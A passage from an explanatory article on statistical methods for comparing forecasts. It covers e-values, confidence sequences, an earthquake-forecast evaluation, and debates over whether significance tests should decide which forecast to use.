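E is the payoff of a one-euro bet that the forecast will do better. Suppose the baseline gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day and the forecast gives 50 percent. Under the Brier score, d is 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24 if it rains and 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16 if it does not, so L is 0.16. If the forecaster's 50 percent is correct, money grows fastest with a stake of λ = 1/6. Each euro then becomes 1.25 euros on a rainy day and 0.83 on a dry one. If the true chance of rain is 40 percent, the forecast and the baseline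 are equally good, and the bet is fair because its average payoff is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.83 = 1.

The evaluator starts with one euro and stakes all her money each day. If it rains on seven of the first ten days, the euro becomes 1.25⁷ × 0.83³ ≈ 2.76 euros. If the baseline is at least as good on every occasion, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check her total every day, stop whenever she likes, and reject the hypothesis that the baseline is at least as good at the 5 percent level once she has 20 euros.

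E-values from several years can be multiplied together if each year's bets are fair given everything that happened before. Suppose five years of bets, each starting with a new euro, end with 3, 0.5, 4, 2 and 2.5 euros. The product is 30, which is what one euro would have become if the evaluator had carried her winnings forward. This exceeds 20, the threshold for rejection at the 5 percent level. The average of e-values is also an e-value, even if the years depend on each other in an unknown way, but here it is only 2.4.

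A test based on e-values has less power than one with a fixed sample. The inverse of an e-value is a valid p-value, so 2.76 euros after ten days correspond to a p-value of 36 percent. An exact calculation for a sample of ten days fixed in advance gives 5.5 percent. If the true chance of rain is 50 percent, the bettor needs roughly 220 days for an 80 percent chance of reaching 20 euros, while a one-sided test with a fixed sample needs 155 days for the same power. That comparison favors the e-value because the bettor used the best possible stake. With a poor stake, the money grows more slowly or shrinks even if the forecast is better.

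The null hypothesis is that the baseline is at least as good on every occasion, given what was known at the time. Rejecting it shows that the forecast was better on some occasions. Henzi and Ziegel consider this test most suitable for comparing a new method with an established benchmark, where the new method should at least be better in some situations.

### Intervals that remain valid at every check

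Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test one forecast's average advantage over another up to each date. They also construct a confidence sequence, an interval for that average that the evaluator updates after every forecast occasion. A 95 percent confidence sequence has at least a 95 percent probability of containing the true average at all dates at once, whereas an ordinary interval has this guarantee for only one date. The method needs scores with a known bound, such as the Brier score, but it allows the quality of either forecast to change over time.

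One example compares win probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with those from Las Vegas betting odds for 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game onward, roughly four seasons in, the whole confidence interval favoured the betting odds. Someone who had checked after every game could have stopped there without raising the risk of a false conclusion above 5 percent.

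These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. For independent normal score differences with known variance, one standard construction reaches

√[(1 + 1/u) × (ln(1 + u) + 2 ln 20)]

standard errors on each side of the mean, where u is the number of observations divided by a constant that the evaluator sets in advance. At its narrowest, near u = 8, this is 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. Detecting an effect size of 0.3 with 80 percent power then takes up to 167 months, or 14 years, compared with a little over seven years for a single test at a date fixed in advance. A forecast with a large advantage will often be recognised sooner.

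For rare events, the number of forecasts needed depends on the method. Coelho shows that, for prediction intervals that leave out a share α of outcomes, methods that use only the range of the score difference need on the order of 1/α times as many forecasts as his own sequence, which accounts for how rarely outcomes fall outside the interval.

### Five years of earthquake forecasts

Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, applies several of these ideas to real data. Alim forecasts the weekly number of earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more in 17 map cells over the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia. The paper compares a small neural network with simpler models, including a linear model for counts and ETAS, a model in which each earthquake temporarily raises the expected number of later ones.

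For one set of comparisons, Alim refits the models each year on all earlier data and computes a yearly deviance, a measure of misfit for counts that is lower for better forecasts. Alim then compares two models with a paired t-test on their yearly deviances from 2019 to 2023. This t-test on yearly means has little power with N = 5. To reach 80 percent power, the average yearly gain must be about 1.7 times its standard deviation across years.

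The network beat the linear model in all five years, with a deviance 6.6 percent lower and a p-value of 1.8 percent. But the linear model could not represent lasting differences between cells. When Alim gave the linear model a separate constant for each cell, the network's gain fell to 3.4 percent, the p-value rose to 57 percent, and the network won in two of the five years.

Even that gain came from one of the 4,420 cell-weeks. The linear model forecast practically zero earthquakes for a cell that had none from 2010 to 2019, and two then occurred there in one week of April 2020. Without that week in that cell, the network was 0.7 percent worse. The t-test result was a good reason for caution, since one extraordinary year raises the scatter between years along with the mean. But finding the source of the gain required inspecting the individual scores.

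In another comparison, Alim averages the log scores of all cells within each week and runs a Diebold–Mariano test on the 144 weekly differences, allowing for correlation over four weeks. The averaging avoids treating the 17 cells in a week as independent. Alim also reports the minimum detectable difference, which is 2.8 standard errors for 80 percent power.

In this comparison, a version of ETAS that allows for extra variation in the counts beat the network's log score by 0.0032. The minimum detectable difference was 0.0045 and the p-value was 4.3 percent. Alim concludes that 144 weeks are too few to say which model is better.

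The conclusion is reasonable, but comparing the observed difference of 0.0032 with the minimum detectable difference of 0.0045 adds no evidence for it. The standard error is about 0.0016, so the observed difference is 2.0 standard errors, which is significant at the 5 percent level. Any difference between 1.96 and 2.8 standard errors is significant but smaller than the minimum detectable difference. Requiring more than 2.8 would amount to testing at the 0.5 percent level. The minimum detectable difference is useful for judging, before seeing the results, whether 144 weeks could reveal a difference that matters.

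A better reason for caution is that the network's training involves random choices. Alim trained it five times and averaged the scores. ETAS scored better every time, but the difference was significant in only two runs, and in one it was just 0.0004.

Alim then froze the models and forecast a new period, from January 2024 to September 2026. The network's deviance was 48 percent lower than that of the linear model with a constant for each cell. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake in January 2024 had set off a sequence far larger than any in the training data, and the linear model then forecast up to 685 earthquakes in one cell in one week. From May 2024, all the models were within about 6 percent of each other. The five earlier years contained no comparable sequence, so no way of combining them could have revealed this difference.

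## Should the 5 percent level decide which forecast to use?

After the invented year, the test failed to reject, with a one-sided p-value of 5.6 percent, but a manager still has to send out a forecast next month, and keeping the baseline is also a choice. A significance test is used to judge whether the record is strong evidence that the forecast is better. Choosing which forecast to use next is a separate decision, in which the 5 percent level has no special role.

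### Choosing the better average

Suppose the forecast and the baseline cost the same, and the manager had no reason beforehand to expect either to score better. Her best estimate of the forecast's advantage next month is then the observed mean score difference, so she should use the forecast whenever that mean is above zero. She can use the standard error to judge how likely she is to be wrong, but it does not change which option has the better expected score.

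Keeping the baseline until a two-sided 5 percent test rejects is equivalent to having a strong prior opinion in its favour. In the invented year, the standard error is 0.058 and the cutoff is 2.20, so the forecast would have to beat the baseline by more than 0.128 a month on average. A manager who chooses whichever did better on average would demand that much only if she had already seen another equally noisy year in which the baseline won by 0.128 a month.

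The table compares the two rules after 12 independent months with a standard deviation of 0.2. The true advantage is 0.06 a month in either direction, an effect size of 0.3.

| Better option | Rule | Chance of using the forecast | Average gain per month over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Better average | 85% | 0.051 |
| Forecast | 5 percent test | 16% | 0.010 |
| Baseline | Better average | 15% | −0.009 |
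| Baseline | 5 percent test | under 1% | about 0 |

By using the test, the manager avoids a small expected loss but gives up a much larger expected gain. The test is the better rule only if she thought beforehand that the forecast had more than about an 82 percent chance of being worse than the baseline. Morlidge found that half of business forecasts did not improve on a no-change forecast, which would put that chance nearer 50 percent.

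### Kunst's objection

Kunst (2003) argues in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy* that significance tests are the wrong tool for choosing a forecast, whatever their power. A forecaster has to pick one of several models, but a test can fail to rank them. The test's null hypothesis is also implausible from the start, because two different simplifications of a complicated economy will almost never have exactly equal expected scores.

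Kunst also objects to what he calls double checks. An out-of-sample comparison already penalises an elaborate model for its estimation error, and a significance test penalises it again. He compares this with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard rule for choosing models that rewards fit and penalises each parameter. In 1988 Linhart proposed a test of whether two AIC values differ significantly, but time-series researchers generally ignored it. Kunst sees no better reason to test the difference between two average forecast errors.

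In *On the usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano test*, Costantini and Kunst estimate that in long records AIC picks a larger model about 14 percent of the time when the smaller one is true. If a test at the 5 percent level were independent of AIC's choice, requiring both to favour the larger model would cut that chance to 0.7 percent. The two decisions are related, so the real bias towards the smaller model is weaker.

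Kunst's simulations only partly support the argument. In one, he fitted two simple models to 100 observations and tested their next ten forecasts. Averaged over the processes he simulated, the 5 percent test found no significant difference between them about 90 percent of the time, which is unsurprising with ten forecasts. In another, he used an autoregression unless a rival was significantly better. This generally gave more accurate forecasts than picking the model with the lower past error, because the autoregression was the more robust model. When he made a different model the default, using the test improved accuracy for some processes and reduced it for others.

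Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, ran larger experiments, simulating 1,000 series for each setting. They compared the models' forecasts over the second half of each series and then forecast the next value. The table gives the mean squared error of that last forecast for two kinds of series modelled on real data. The simple model is an autoregression, and its rival also uses past shocks.

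| Simulated series | Observations | Always the simple model | Lower past error | Simple model unless the 5 percent test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output growth (× 10,000) | 100 | 1.115 | 1.113 | 1.112 |
| US output growth (× 10,000) | 200 | 1.037 | 1.041 | 1.038 |
| UK inflation | 100 | 0.174 | 0.183 | 0.181 |
| UK inflation | 200 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.183 |

The differences for output growth are negligible. For inflation, the paper concludes that the test made forecasts worse in every variant, but these figures show the opposite. Choosing by the test did better than choosing the model with the lower past error because it nearly always meant keeping the simple model, which forecast better.

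In one of the other two experiments, where the larger model was correct and contained the simple one, adding the test usually made forecasts worse, except when the simple model was true or nearly so. In the other, both models were too simple for the data, and the test helped in 34 of 48 settings with 100 observations and in 25 of 48 with 200. The abstract of the published version, *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2021), reports some gains in small samples but concludes that the evidence was mainly against the practice.

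The test therefore helps when the baseline is the better forecaster, just as any strong prior in its favour would. An analyst with reason to trust the baseline can act on that directly, for example by requiring a larger gain from the rival, but there is no reason the required gain should be 1.96 standard errors. For stable linear models, *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2018) gives the rule that a predictor is worth keeping if its expected t-statistic is above 1. Clark and McCracken's test of forecasts that include estimation error has the same break-even point.

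### Armstrong's case against the tests

In *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting* (2007), the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong objects to significance tests in published research. He argues that researchers and readers often misinterpret them, that journals are biased against results that fail to reject the null hypothesis, and that nobody usually believes the null hypothesis anyway. He also thinks a test draws attention away from the size of the improvement.

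Armstrong's main example is the M3-Competition, a large contest between forecasting methods. Its organisers reported in 2000 that combining three methods gave an error 4.7 percent lower than that of the typical method among the three. Koning and colleagues applied significance tests in 2005 and wrote that the superiority of combining "has not been proven". Armstrong replied that they had compared the combination with the best of its components, which a forecaster can rarely identify in advance. He also listed 30 earlier comparisons. Combining reduced the error in all of them, by 3.4 to 24.2 percent and by 12.5 percent on average. Several had only a handful of forecasts, and their results might not have been significant if tested separately.

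Armstrong is right that the 30 results together are far more informative than 30 separate verdicts on significance, for the same reason that judging each year separately wastes information. But much of the M3 dispute was about which comparison to make, and a test against the typical component would have addressed the original claim. Armstrong also gives no standard error for his average.

The journal published comments by Stekler (one of Koning's co-authors), Ord (*Comments on "significance tests harm progress in forecasting"*, 2007) and Goodwin (*Should we be using significance tests in forecasting research?*, 2007). In his reply, *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted* (2007), Armstrong writes that all three agreed that researchers often misuse the tests and that readers misread them. Two rejected his main point, that the tests are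 unnecessary even when people use them correctly.

Armstrong and Kunst object to different uses of significance tests. Armstrong still allows a test as a step in a forecasting procedure, such as deciding whether to adjust for seasons, which is close to the use Kunst rejects. The evidence here seems to favour Kunst. Armstrong himself cites a simulation by Goodwin and Lawton in which correcting judgmental forecasts for bias only after a significant test was less accurate than always correcting them.

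### When a better average is not enough

The better average is a poor guide if the analyst found the forecast by trying many candidates. Suppose 20 candidates are all as good as the baseline, and their monthly score differences are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 12 months, the best of them will beat the baseline by about 0.11 a month on average, slightly more than the forecast in the invented year did. An ordinary one-sided 5 percent test gives little protection, because at least one of the 20 will probably pass it by chance, as with 20 yearly tests.

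White (2000) and Hansen (2005) developed tests for comparing many rivals with one benchmark. For a single rival, the null hypothesis is that the benchmark's expected loss is no higher than the rival's, as *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) explains. With many rivals, the analyst compares the largest observed advantage over the benchmark with the largest that chance would produce. In the example, the best candidate would need a mean advantage of about 0.16 to reject the null.

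Switching can also be expensive. Kunst thinks the extra cost of a sophisticated model is small for professional forecasters, and that their managers may even prefer one for its prestige. The cost is higher for a shop that has to buy software and retrain staff. If switching costs the equivalent of 0.6 points of score, the gain has to exceed 0.05 points a month if the shop uses the forecast for 12 months, or 0.20 if it uses it for only three. These thresholds depend on the cost and the period of use, not on the standard error.

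A one-sided 5 percent cutoff suits a manager who had no prior preference and considers wrongly switching 19 times as bad as wrongly keeping the baseline, a ratio few managers would choose.

A strict standard is easiest to justify when someone publicly claims forecasting skill. *Ensemble distributional forecasting for insurance loss reserving* (2022) proposes new ways to forecast insurance claims and tests them against existing methods. It uses the Diebold–Mariano test as a conservative check on its own proposals, citing the finding that the test favours simple benchmarks. A critic quoted in the blog post *I respond to E. J.’s response to our response to his comment* (2017) argues that a reasonable sceptic will stay unconvinced as long as the data are compatible with no effect. The post agrees that tests can be valuable, but disputes that research always needs them.

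Another blog post, *Diary For Statistical War Correspondents on the Latest Ban on Speech* (2019), warns that without thresholds researchers would find it easier to talk up results that failed to reach significance. A forecast supplier has the same temptation. A buyer can reasonably ask for significance before believing the supplier's claim, and still use the forecast if it is cheap and has done better on average.

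### What to report

A result that is "not significant" can mean that the forecast is no better than the baseline or that the record is too short to tell. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes a slightly better system with two one-sided null hypotheses, that the forecast is at least as good as the baseline and that it is no better than the baseline. Rejecting the first means the forecast is worse, and rejecting the second means it is better. If neither test rejects, the comparison is undecided.

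The mean score difference with a confidence interval contains more information. For the invented year, the 95 percent interval is

0.10 ± 2.20 × 0.058, or about −0.03 to 0.23.

The interval includes zero, in agreement with the two-sided test. The data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain more than twice the observed one. If a gain of 0.05 a month would cover the cost of the forecaster's time, the year's data are not enough to tell whether she is worth hiring, because the interval includes values on both sides of 0.05. The interval has the same weaknesses as the test, since it uses the same standard error. For example, its width would be zero after 20 years without a flood.

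The report should also give the minimum detectable difference. With 12 independent months and a standard deviation of 0.2, it is about 0.18 a month for a two-sided 5 percent t-test with 80 percent power, well above the 0.05 that would matter here.

Showing that a forecast is no better than its baseline requires a separate test. The evaluator chooses the smallest gain that would matter, here 0.05, and tests the null hypothesis that the true gain is at least that large. She can reject it at the 5 percent level if the upper end of a 90 percent confidence interval for the gain is below 0.05. In the invented year that interval runs from about 0 to 0.20, so she can't reject it. If the forecast has no advantage, she needs about 99 months of data for an 80 percent chance of showing that the gain is below 0.05.

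An equivalence test is stricter because it requires the difference to be small in both directions. The whole 90 percent interval must lie between −0.05 and 0.05, and achieving the same power takes about 137 months.

Many reports compare forecasts at several horizons or for several variables, and separate 90 percent intervals will then miss at least one true value more than 10 percent of the time. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, propose simultaneous confidence bands for skill scores, which contain all the true values together with a stated probability. Each interval is

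estimated skill ± c × its standard error,

and c grows with the number of comparisons. In the simpler version, which uses the Bonferroni correction, a 90 percent band has c = 1.64 for one comparison, 2.50 for eight and 2.87 for 24. The other version, called sup-t, allows for correlation between the estimates and is usually a little narrower. The standard errors come from a block bootstrap that keeps all the scores from one occasion together.

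Pohle and colleagues compare two models of US output growth, inflation and a short-term interest rate over 116 quarters. One model's coefficients and volatility change over time, while the benchmark's stay constant. Over all variables and horizons, the time-varying model's skill was 1.8 percent for forecasts of the mean, with a 90 percent interval from −14.4 to 18 percent. For forecasts of the whole distribution, its skill was 6.2 percent, with an interval from −2.3 to 14.7 percent. Neither result would be statistically significant, although the second interval rules out large losses and the first does not. One quarter ahead, the skill for the mean was 13.4 percent, and the band covering all eight horizons ran from 0.3 to 26.5 percent at that horizon.

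In simulations by Pohle and colleagues, the simultaneous bands had close to the intended 90 percent coverage when scores were independent over time. Coverage fell when scores were strongly correlated over time, especially with 100 observations and many comparisons. They therefore recommend the wider Bonferroni bands for time series, but even these can be too narrow when the record is short.
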